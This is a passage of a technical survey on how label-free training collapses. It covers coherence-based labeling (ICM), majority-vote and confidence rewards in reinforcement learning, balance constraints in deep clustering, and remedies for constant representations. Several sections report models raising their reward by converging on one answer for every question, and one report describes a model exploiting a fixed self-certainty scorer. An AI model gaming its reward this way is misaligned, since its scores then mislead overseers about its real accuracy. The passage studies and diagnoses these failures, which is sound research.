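ICM had its highest accuracy on TruthfulQA, but the constraint used there leaked information from the correct labels, which weakens this evidence. The constraint also weakens the test with wrong starting labels, which used TruthfulQA too, because a single correction could have spread to the other answers to the same question.

The leak probably accounts for a small part of the improvement over the base model's 60%, because the run without logical rules, which did not use the constraint, was only moderately less accurate. A cleaner test would use a logical rule written without consulting the correct labels.

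### Moral judgments and an always-true benchmark

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments with four base models. ICM was at least 81% accurate with every model on 2,024 statements from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments by crowd workers. Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied by question type. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant.

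A third test used 8,094 statements that people in a particular group have, or should have, a particular human right. The base models failed to affirm these rights in 12.0% of cases and ICM in 4.1%, which Alizadeh and colleagues interpret as a reduction in social bias. But a program that labeled every statement "True" would have an error rate of zero, so a lower error rate could reflect either better judgment or a drift toward labeling everything "True". The test would need to include false statements to distinguish the two.

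### Coherence as joint likelihood

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They measure coherence as a joint log probability, with the base model predicting each answer only from the ones before it. ICM has the model predict each answer from all the others. The two scores are highest for similar labelings when the dataset is large enough that a few more examples hardly change any prediction.

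Qiu and colleagues illustrate joint likelihood with choices of sauce. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, with mustard or another sauce on the burger and ketchup or another sauce on the fries. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most popular pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the other four. The most coherent set of answers can therefore consist of answers that are not the most probable individually. Coherence can correct individual mistakes this way, but it can also favor a uniform set of wrong answers.

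For the toy predictor that only counts labels, the joint probability of 100 "True" labels is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 100/101 = 1/101

The natural logarithm of the constant labeling's probability is −4.6, so it still beats labels predicted at 90% each, which score −10.5. The theory also describes coherence in terms of compression, because a more probable set of answers has a shorter description. The constant labeling takes about 7 bits to describe, compared with 15 for the labels that follow a real concept.

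Joint likelihood can nevertheless exclude some constant labelings that score well under ICM. Suppose a base model, given the 100 items, assigns a one-in-a-million probability to all of them being true. The joint log probability of the constant labeling is then −13.8, which is worse than −10.5. But when the prompt contains 99 "True" labels, the model may predict the hundredth with near certainty. ICM's score uses only such predictions, so it can remain near −1 however improbable the whole labeling is.

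Under the simpler definition in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025), a model is coherent if it gives the same output for equivalent inputs, such as two wordings of one question. A model that gives the same output for every input is therefore perfectly coherent.

### What the theory guarantees

The main guarantees in the theory of Qiu and colleagues apply when some correct labels are available. With N labeled items chosen at random, the difference between a labeling's accuracy on those items and on the whole dataset is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

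√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where χ is the coherence in bits, a negative number. High coherence therefore ensures that the accuracy on the labeled items is representative, but that accuracy can still be poor. For a constant labeling of 10,000 items under the toy predictor, χ is about −13.3. With 500 labeled items and δ at 0.05, the bound is 18 percentage points. If the constant labeling gets half of the labeled items right, the theorem puts its overall accuracy between 32% and 68%.

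The theorem leads to a method that scores each labeling by its accuracy on the labeled items minus this bound, then chooses the labeling with the highest score. In the toy example, it would still choose the constant labeling, which scores 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. The correct labeling, with each label predicted at 90%, scores 1 − 1.75 = −0.75 because its description is much longer. The correct labeling would score higher than the constant one only with about 5,000 labeled items, half the dataset. Fewer labeled items would be needed if the base model could predict the correct labels more confidently.

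Qiu and colleagues also prove that the best prior for this method, judged by a worst-case lower bound on accuracy, is the one closest to the process that generated the data. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. They also conjecture that maximizing coherence can work without any labeled items, because the base model already contains information from its training text, but they offer only a heuristic argument for this.

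They acknowledge that the search can settle on coherent falsehoods. To prevent this, they require the correct answers to be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the base model. This condition does not exclude constant labelings, because a constant labeling can be more coherent than the correct answers even when the correct answers are more coherent than average. A search for the maximum would then choose the constant labeling over the correct answers.

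In their experiments, maximizing coherence improved accuracy but risked collapse. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered 100 GSM8K problems at a time and repeatedly revised some answers in light of the others. To reduce collapse, the program drew half of its new answers from predictions based on the original context. Over 100 seeds, average accuracy in the best configuration rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, although picking the best of 40 noisy results exaggerates the peak.

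In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds of revision. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis referred to "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other setups gave less consistent results. The shared style made the answers easier to predict from one another, whether or not they were correct.

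## Training a model on its own agreement without ending at one answer

ICM searches for labels while the base model stays fixed. Other methods train a model on its own answers. The model can then raise its score by solving more questions, but also by changing its answers until they agree. Giving every question the same answer produces perfect agreement and requires no knowledge of the questions.

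Most of these methods use reinforcement learning. The training program samples several answers from the model, gives each a reward, and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, introduced a version for test questions without an answer key, in which an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer among the samples and 0 otherwise.

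### Eight samples, five to three

Suppose a model answers a math question eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times. Each 12 earns a reward of 1 for matching the majority and each 15 earns 0, so the average reward is 0.625. Training typically subtracts this average from each reward, leaving +0.375 for a 12 and −0.625 for a 15. This makes 12 more probable, whether or not it is correct. Once all eight answers are 12, every reward equals the average of 1, so the question no longer changes the model.

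Accuracy on this question rises from 62.5% to 100% if 12 is correct, and falls from 37.5% to 0% if 15 is correct. The reward rises from 0.625 to 1 either way. It would also be 1 if the model answered 7 all eight times, or answered 7 to every question in the dataset.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if that answer remains the majority and every update makes it more probable. They checked the first condition with 1,024 samples per question, but by default they trained with eight. If the model answers 12 with probability 5/8 and 15 otherwise, then 15 wins outright in about 14% of draws of eight and ties in another 21%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this sampling error from cases where the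 model's most probable answer is itself wrong. Drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error, and it can speed up collapse. In one comparison by He and colleagues, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer.

Other methods reward confidence directly. An entropy reward is higher when the model concentrates its next-token probabilities on a few tokens. Self-certainty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far those probabilities are from uniform. In the table, an answer is a single token with two possible values, one of which has probability p, so self-certainty is ½ ln(1/(2p)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

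| Reward | p = 0.625 | p = 0.999 | As p approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, samples split in proportion to p | 0.625 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Minus the entropy | −0.66 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Self-certainty | 0.03 | 2.76 | No upper limit |

A fixed answer reaches the maximum of the first two rewards and can push self-certainty as high as the model's numerical precision allows. The confidence rewards cover every token, so the model has to make its whole response constant, including the reasoning. This can produce odd text before the answers become constant. He et al. found that entropy rewards led to repetition. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each additional token multiplies that probability by at most 1.

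### Early gains, then one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes over 32 samples to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized for math. The training data were DAPO's 17,398 problems, mostly competition math. At first, accuracy on three other sets of competition problems rose about as fast as in training with correct answers. It roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps, about half a pass through the data. By step 1,200, the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1.

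A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH when trained for more than two passes.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 1,024 science questions with majority votes as the reward. It improved at first, but after 500 steps it collapsed toward a single output that maximized agreement. The vote counts only final answers, so correct and meaningless reasoning earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. Of the models compared, only the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B benefited from majority voting.

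The evidence on confidence rewards is mixed. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from entropy minimization across several model families. Gains were especially large for math models whose initial scores were near zero because they often failed to follow instructions, so some of the improvement probably came from learning the answer format. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports no sign that a model exploited a self-certainty reward computed from its own current probabilities. Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tested. A study by He and colleagues found a slow decline but no collapse within one pass through the data. The studies used different models, data and training lengths, so a short stable run is weak evidence that longer training would be safe.

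Fine-tuning on self-generated labels can fail in a similar way without reinforcement learning. Shrivastava and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models on large datasets, generating new true/false labels between updates. Some of their methods fell to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes. That is close to chance on their roughly balanced data, so the labels may have become constant or random.

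### More questions make collapse more likely

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO. Each run took 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable on subsets of 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on subsets of 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three seeds. The 32-problem run went through its data 600 times and the 512-problem run fewer than 38 times, so repetition alone does not explain the collapse.

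Training on wrong majority answers did not cause collapse when the training set was small. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, all the majority answers on these problems were wrong, but accuracy on other math problems had improved. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behavior much.

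Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. In Ding's model, each question has two possible answers and its own parameter, and all the questions share another parameter that moves every answer in the same direction. With three samples per question, the average push toward the preferred answer is proportional to

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

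where p is the probability of one of the two answers. With N questions, each question's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from all of them. Larger datasets therefore slow the separate questions down and give a small shared bias more time to grow. The bias grows while the questions are undecided, which here means that p lies between about 0.21 and 0.79. Once the questions are more certain than that, they resist it.

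If all questions start equally confident, with half preferring each answer, collapse begins at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(F*/F₀))

questions. Here λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, F₀ is the initial push and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest possible push. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for the preferred answer, close to the five-to-three split, F₀ is about 0.058 and the formula gives about 510 questions. The simulated threshold was 536. Above it, the average reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

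Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare the sums of two groups of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse in every run, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was less reliable at predicting which ordinary networks would collapse. One had almost no questions in the undecided range at the start, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the theory is a plausible explanation of He and colleagues' threshold but can't be used to calculate a safe dataset size.

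### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Correct answers needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels from the original model | None | Labels do not improve with the model |
| Early stopping | A small held-out set | No further gains after the peak |
| Penalty for leaving the original model | None | More memory and less steady training |
| Training on easier questions | None if agreement measures difficulty | Discards most of the data |
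| Verified answers | One for each question checked | Labeling, or a reliable checking tool |

If the labels are fixed before training, a constant answer earns a reward only on questions that already have that label. Shafayat and colleagues trained on majority votes from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes and reached comparable accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues also avoided collapse with a fixed set of labels. However, for a method that fine-tunes on the model's initial predictions after enforcing logical rules, fixed labels worked significantly worse than new ones on small datasets. With bootstrapping, larger datasets still gave no improvement over small ones. Fixed labels also don't prevent collapse if the original labels are nearly constant.

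Unlike fixed labels, a fixed scorer rates any text the trained model writes, so the model can search for text that scores well. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, a model quickly learned to exploit self-certainty scores from a fixed copy of the original model.

**Early stopping.** Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. This method takes little labeling for mathematics, but it requires questions that people can answer and that resemble the intended task.

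**A penalty for leaving the original model.** This remedy reduces the reward by β times the trained model's KL divergence from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a constant answer a probability of one in a million on some question. If we count only the final answer, the penalty for always giving it is β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. Shafayat and colleagues used β = 0.001, which would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.986, still far above the 0.625 of the five-to-three split. Their model still collapsed. A study by He and colleagues used β = 0.005, which would leave a reward of 0.93, and found that the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. In this example, β would have to exceed about 0.027 for the constant answer to score worse than the original split.

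Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, judged either by how often the original model answered correctly or by how often its samples agreed. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Three passes through a third of the data take about as many steps as one pass through all of it, so the comparison with the collapsed run is reasonable. Each subset still contained about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 that led to collapse for He and colleagues, who used a different model. The results suggest that difficulty matters as well as size, as Ding's theory predicts. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still cause collapse. Selecting by agreement also keeps questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

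*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ordinary majority-vote training with a version that ignored every wrong majority answer. Performance improved and then fell rapidly with ordinary training, but remained stable with the filter. Finding every wrong majority requires the correct answer to every question, so the result doesn't show how well training would work with only a small set of verified answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with a tool before they influence the vote, which requires a suitable tool.

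Training a model on correct examples before label-free training can also help. Rahman and colleagues first trained Llama3.2-3B on step-by-step solutions to 43,500 math problems, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. Majority-vote training then improved the model, especially when they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The instruction-tuned version of the same model did not improve. Training on correct examples first requires far more verified data than early stopping does.

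Comparing answers across rewordings may make collapse less likely in practice, although the trivial optimum remains. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote accuracy declined sharply for three Qwen models trained on MATH, while a method that also used rephrased questions remained stable.

Ding tested a bonus for varied answers across each batch, which penalizes a constant answer. The bonus prevented collapse in the simulations without reducing accuracy. In the small Transformer, it kept the two answers balanced, but the model assigned them in an arbitrary pattern and accuracy still fell to chance. Like the entropy term in neuro-symbolic learning, the bonus is unsuitable for data with imbalanced classes.

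### Signs of collapse without correct answers

In the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped as accuracy began to fall. A user can monitor both without labels. A high reward is not enough to diagnose collapse, because the reward also approached 1 in He and colleagues' stable run on 32 problems. It can be high whether a model has settled on a separate answer for each question or gives the same answer to all of them.

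Counting final answers across unrelated questions distinguishes the two. If the model starts giving the same number as its answer to most of a varied set of math problems, it has probably collapsed. On true/false data, the user needs to know roughly what share of the answers should be true to interpret the count, and a balanced count would not have revealed the arbitrary pattern in Ding's Transformer.

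Entropy is harder to interpret. In experiments by He and colleagues, it fell faster under majority voting than in training with correct answers. But when Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, it produced nearly random text before its constant answer, so a user who watched only for falling entropy would have missed the collapse.

He and colleagues also propose a measure called the Model Collapse Step, the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those based on correct answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. Calculating the measure as defined requires correct answers, although they describe it as needing none. A user without labels would need a substitute, such as the answer count.

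## Keeping a clustering network from putting everything in one group

Ding's bonus for varied answers resembles the remedies that computer-vision researchers use in deep clustering, where a network sorts unlabeled images into groups, or clusters, and trains to predict each image's cluster. Because the clusters depend on the network's own features, training can make prediction easier by merging clusters. Once every image is in the same cluster, prediction is perfect but the labels contain no information.

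### DeepCluster's two safeguards

Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, introduced DeepCluster, which alternates between two steps:

1. The k-means algorithm divides the images into k clusters. It chooses labels yₙ and cluster centers c that minimize (1/N) Σ ‖f(xₙ) − c(yₙ)‖², where f(xₙ) is the network's feature vector for image n.
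2. The network trains to predict these labels, minimizing −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ).

The process starts from a network with random weights, whose features already contain some information. A classifier trained on such features reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing would get 0.1%.

Giving all images the same features and the same label minimizes both of DeepCluster's losses, the k-means loss and the classification loss. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, explain why DeepCluster avoids this in practice. The features stay fixed while k-means assigns labels, so k-means spreads its centers out to cover them. The labels then stay fixed while the network trains, so training tends to separate the features of different clusters.

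Caron and colleagues also added two safeguards. When a cluster becomes empty, the program picks a non-empty cluster at random, places a new center next to that cluster's center and divides the cluster's images between the two centers. During training, the program draws images equally often from each cluster, which is equivalent to weighting each image by one divided by the size of its cluster. With clusters of 900 and 100 images, a network that always predicted the larger one would be wrong on about half of the sampled images instead of a tenth.

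Neither safeguard controls cluster sizes. If 1,000 images were split into clusters of 999 and one, neither cluster would be empty, so the program would not change the split.

### Rewarding variety and confidence together

Mutual-information objectives put the protection into the score itself. They maximize

I = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the average prediction over the dataset and H(Y given X) is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The first term is high when the labels vary across items, and the second is low when the network is confident about each item. The table gives both in bits for 100 items with two possible labels.

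| Predictions | H(Y) | H(Y given X) | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" for every item, with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half for every item | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 "True" and 50 "False", with certainty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same labels reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 "True" and 10 "False", with certainty | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The objective gives its lowest possible score to a network that puts every input in the same group or outputs one half for every input. But any confident split into equal halves gets the highest score, even a random one. Most methods make arbitrary splits harder to learn by requiring the network to give an image the same label after it is cropped or distorted.

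The last row shows a preference for equal groups. If 90 items are true, a half-and-half split scores higher than the correct labels when the network is more than about 88% confident in each label.

### Equal sizes by optimal transport

SeLa, a method by Asano and colleagues, requires clusters of equal size (equipartition). It chooses labels that minimize the same prediction loss as DeepCluster's second step, with exactly N/K of the N items in each of the K clusters. This is an optimal transport problem, in which the goal is to find the cheapest way to move goods from sources to destinations with fixed capacities. The items are the sources, the clusters are the destinations, and the cost of putting item i in cluster y is −log p(y | xᵢ).

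An exact solution would take too long for millions of images, so SeLa uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. The algorithm raises the predicted probabilities to a power λ and then alternates between two corrections: it rescales each cluster to the required total, then rescales each item so that its probabilities add up to one. The result has the form

Q = diag(α) P^λ diag(β)

where P holds the predictions, and α and β hold the scaling factors for clusters and items.

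Suppose a network gives cluster A the higher probability for all four items in a small dataset. The probabilities add up to 3 for A and 1 for B, but equal cluster sizes require a total of 2 for each. With λ = 1, the first correction multiplies the A column by 2/3 and the B column by 2. This changes item 4's values from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.40 and 0.80, and dividing both by their sum of 1.20 gives 0.33 and 0.67.

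| Item | Prediction (A, B) | Clusters rescaled | Items rescaled | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.60 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| Total | 3.00, 1.00 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.09, 1.91 | 2.00, 2.00 |

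One round is enough to move items 3 and 4 to cluster B, because the network's outputs favored A least for those two. A larger λ would make the final assignments more decisive.

Sinkhorn balancing uses only how strongly the network favors A for each item relative to the other items. Multiplying the odds in favor of A by a hundred for every item would leave the final column unchanged. The procedure therefore splits a dataset in half even when there is good evidence that every item belongs in one group.

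### Balancing within batches

SeLa balances the whole dataset at once. SwAV, which *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) introduced, balances each training batch separately, with three Sinkhorn rounds on batches of 4,096 images. The network sees two altered versions of an image and learns to predict the balanced assignment of one from the other. The loss is

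(1/N) Σ H(qₙ, pₙ), with equal cluster totals for q

where H(qₙ, pₙ) is the cross-entropy between the balanced assignment qₙ and the prediction pₙ.

Batch size matters even if the full dataset is balanced. In random batches of 16 items from two equally common classes, splitting each batch exactly in half mislabels at least 1.6 items on average, or about 10%. With batches of 4,096, the minimum is about 0.6%.

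DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), replaces exact balancing with two simpler operations. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of itself, which computes

softmax((z − c)/τ)

Here z is the teacher's vector of scores, c is a running average of those scores, and τ is a low temperature. Subtracting c, called centering, prevents one cluster from dominating but pushes the output toward equal probabilities. Dividing by a small τ, called sharpening, has the opposite effect. In an experiment, removing either operation made the output constant. Without centering, the entropy fell to 0, the value when one cluster has all the probability. Without sharpening, it rose to log K, the value for equal probabilities.

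*Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (2026) shows that centering approximates dividing each cluster's probability by the cluster's overall share, which is the first correction in a Sinkhorn round. But *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) modified DINO to make its prototypes, the vectors that represent the clusters, more diverse, and found that centering no longer spread the images over them well enough. Sinkhorn balancing made the assignments much more even, but performance was still 6.7 percentage points below that of ordinary DINO.

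Recent systems still use exact balancing when the aim is to learn features. *dIon* (2026), a model of chemical mass spectra, has 16,384 prototypes and avoids collapse using only sharpening and three Sinkhorn rounds. It follows DINOv2, the successor to DINO.

### The price of equal sizes

Suppose 90 of 100 items belong to one class and 10 to another, and the network must make two groups of 50. The larger class's group can hold only 50 of its 90 items, so at least 40 end up in the wrong group. Accuracy is therefore at most 60%, while giving every item the larger class's label would reach 90%. The smaller class's group contains at least four wrong items for every right one. In general, if a share s of N items belongs to one class, an equal split makes at least N × |s − 0.5| errors.

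Asano and colleagues found little harm from unequal classes. They removed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until one class had a tenth of its images, another had a fifth, and so on. The accuracy of a classifier trained on SeLa's features fell from 79.8% to 77.2%, while that of a fully supervised network fell from 90.2% to 86.8%. But SeLa had 128 clusters for the ten classes, so large classes could fill more clusters than small ones. The test also scored the features, not the cluster labels. The result may therefore not apply to someone who needs exactly two groups and intends to use them as labels.

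Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, found much larger effects from unbalanced batches. They proved that several popular methods, including some that never form clusters explicitly, favor features that divide the data into groups of about equal size. They trained on ImageNet with batches drawn from only a few classes, while keeping each image's overall chance of selection the same. With two classes per batch, ImageNet accuracy fell by 17.7 percentage points for two of the methods and by less than one point for two methods without this preference. To remedy this, they replaced the equal target sizes with a power law, in which a few groups are large and many are small. This improved the features learned from a naturally unbalanced set of wildlife photographs, but the method still requires a guess about the group sizes.

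### Letting group sizes vary

Newer clustering methods replace the strict requirement of equal cluster sizes with a penalty for unequal ones. *P²OT* (Zhang, Ren and He, 2024), an early example, used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest of 100 classes had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Accuracy, averaged over classes, was 28.2% with equal sizes and 35.9% with a penalty. These figures rose to 33.4% and 38.2% when the network learned first from the images it was most confident about. A rule that only set an upper limit on cluster size reached 3.3%, because it let the network assign images to a single cluster early in training.

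Chiang, Pan and Lin (2026), in *CARROT*, use a similar penalty to find groups in networks of papers, products or researchers. Their program minimizes

⟨P, C⟩ − εH(P) + ρ KL(cluster sizes ‖ equal sizes)

where P holds the assignments, C their costs and H(P) their entropy. In the Sinkhorn algorithm, this only changes the scaling factor for each cluster, which the program now raises to the power τ = ρ/(ρ + ε). At τ = 1 the sizes must be equal, and at τ = 0 nothing balances them. CARROT's default settings give τ = 1/3.

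With that value, the four items above have final probabilities of 0.86, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.51 for cluster A, so all four stay in it. A penalty weak enough to allow unequal groups can also allow every item to get the same label.

The penalty alone does not explain CARROT's strong results. The table shows results from a test on a network of physicists with five true groups, the largest containing 50.5% of the people. All versions started with 50 clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures agreement with the true groups, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

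| Version | Clusters found | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 42.2 | 0.10 |
| Size penalty, without competition | 50.0 | 0.09 |
| Size penalty and competition | 6.3 | 0.80 |

"Competition" is a second loss, −Σ πⱼ², where πⱼ is the share of items in cluster j. It rewards large clusters, and on its own it would be lowest with everything in one cluster. The program also periodically deletes clusters that have become very small. Relaxing the sizes helped only when combined with the competition loss. The full method placed 93.2% of the largest group in a single cluster, and the best competing method had an ARI of only 0.40.

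The right strength for the penalty depends on the class sizes, which are unknown. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Looking Up, Try Looking Around*, grouped short texts and found that accuracy was stable for penalty weights from 3.5 to 100 on a balanced dataset, but from 0.03 to 0.1 on strongly unbalanced ones. These ranges don't overlap, so no single weight suited both kinds of dataset.

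Yao and colleagues first run k-means, measure how much its cluster sizes vary, and use that to choose the weight from one of four bands. This needs no labels, but they set the bands after looking at the same eight datasets on which they report results. K-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it could underestimate the imbalance. On a set of tweets whose largest class was 249 times the size of its smallest, the method reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for the best competitor. On a set of news texts where that ratio was 143, it reached 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for the best competitor.

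Unequal class sizes remain difficult for transport-based clustering. *Bootstrap Deep Spectral Clustering with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports 88.3% accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10, 84.3% when the smallest class was half the size of the largest, and 69.7% when it was a tenth the size. The unbalanced sets also contained fewer images, which may explain part of the decline. The method still did better than the other two in the comparison.

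### Balance constraints on true/false labels

For true/false labeling, requiring equal groups rules out labeling everything true or everything false. This is stricter than the mean subtraction in contrast-consistent search, which still allows very uneven splits. The requirement does not determine which group is the true one, because swapping the labels leaves the groups equal in size.

The requirement also assumes that a certain share of the items are true. This is safe only if the dataset's construction guarantees that share, as when comparisons include every pair in both orders. The share of correct answers among a model's solutions to math problems could be anything. In one test by Canavan and colleagues, 99% of the command sequences are safe, so an equal split puts at least 49% of all the sequences in the wrong group.

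A user who knows that 90% of the items are true can set the target sizes to 90% and 10%. This also removes the flip symmetry, since the reversed labeling would label only 10% of the items true. But if only 10% of the items are actually true, the same target causes at least 80% of them to be mislabeled.

Entropy terms rely on the same assumption, though less visibly. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to give answers to which the original model assigns high joint probability, much like the coherence objective of Qiu and colleagues. To prevent collapse to a single answer, the method adds an entropy term, 10 × H(Y), to the average log probability of the answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by an average of 23 percentage points over 13 language tasks, and on six of them the method matched training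 on correct labels.

A weight of 10 is very large if the classes are unequal. With 90 true and 10 false labels, the entropy bonus is 3.3 (using natural logarithms), while any half-and-half split earns 6.9. A random split's labels are hard to predict, but this lowers its score by only about 0.7. If the network can produce such a split, it will score higher than the correct labels.

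## Keeping learned representations from becoming constant

Joint-embedding methods give each item a vector of numbers, called its embedding or representation, instead of sorting items into groups. People can later use these vectors for many tasks. A program makes two views of each item, such as two crops of one photograph, and a network called the encoder learns to give them similar vectors. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a second network, the predictor, learns to predict the vector of one view from the vector of the other.

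The simplest loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

(1/N) Σ ‖f(xₙ) − f(xₙ′)‖²

An encoder that maps every input to the same vector has zero loss. This is also true in a JEPA, because the predictor only has to learn to output that vector.

Difficult predictions push training toward constant representations. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) explains that a predictor trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible targets. Suppose the visible half of an image leaves two equally likely possibilities for the hidden half, which the encoder represents as +1 and −1. The best prediction is 0, with a squared error of 1. The encoder can reduce this error to zero by representing both possibilities with the same number, even though the hidden half is no easier to guess.

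*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, in which the model maps all inputs to nearly identical vectors, from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors vary in only a few directions. For example, if the two numbers in each vector are always equal, as in (1, 1) and (−2, −2), different inputs can still have different vectors, but the second number adds no information.

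### Remedies that change the optimum

Some methods add a term to the loss so that giving every input the same vector no longer minimizes it. Others leave that solution optimal but steer training away from it.

| Remedy | Examples | Is a constant vector still optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing different items apart | SimCLR | No |
| Penalizing low variance and correlated dimensions | VICReg, Barlow Twins | No |
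| Fixing the distribution of the vectors | LeJEPA | No |
| Stopping the gradient on one branch | SimSiam, BYOL | Yes |
| Using a slowly updated copy for the targets | BYOL | Yes |

SimCLR pushes the representations of different items apart. Given one view of an item, the encoder is trained to pick out the other view from a batch that also contains views of other items. If the encoder gives every item the same vector and there are 256 candidates, the correct one gets a probability of 1/256, for a loss of ln 256, or about 5.5. An encoder that separates the items can get a much lower loss. The method needs many items to compare, and SimCLR works best with batches of thousands.

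*IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) removes this requirement by storing one vector for every item in the dataset. It trains the encoder to match the stored vectors and pushes them apart with a penalty, the average of max(0, Gᵢⱼ)² over all pairs, where Gᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of two stored vectors. The penalty equals 1 if all the vectors are identical and 0 if no two have a positive similarity. The method works even with one item per batch, and it outperformed the other methods tested on medical images with batches of 1 to 64. Its main drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the dataset's size.

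**Variance and covariance penalties.** VICReg adds two penalties to the distance between views. The variance penalty is the average of max(0, 1 − σⱼ) over the dimensions, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of dimension j within the batch. The covariance penalty is the sum of the squared covariances between different dimensions, divided by the number of dimensions. The table shows both penalties for two-dimensional vectors, where z and w are independent standard normal draws.

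| Vectors | Variance penalty | Covariance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 0 |
| (z, z) | 0 | 1 |
| (z, z) or (z, −z), chosen by a coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| (z, w) | 0 | 0 |

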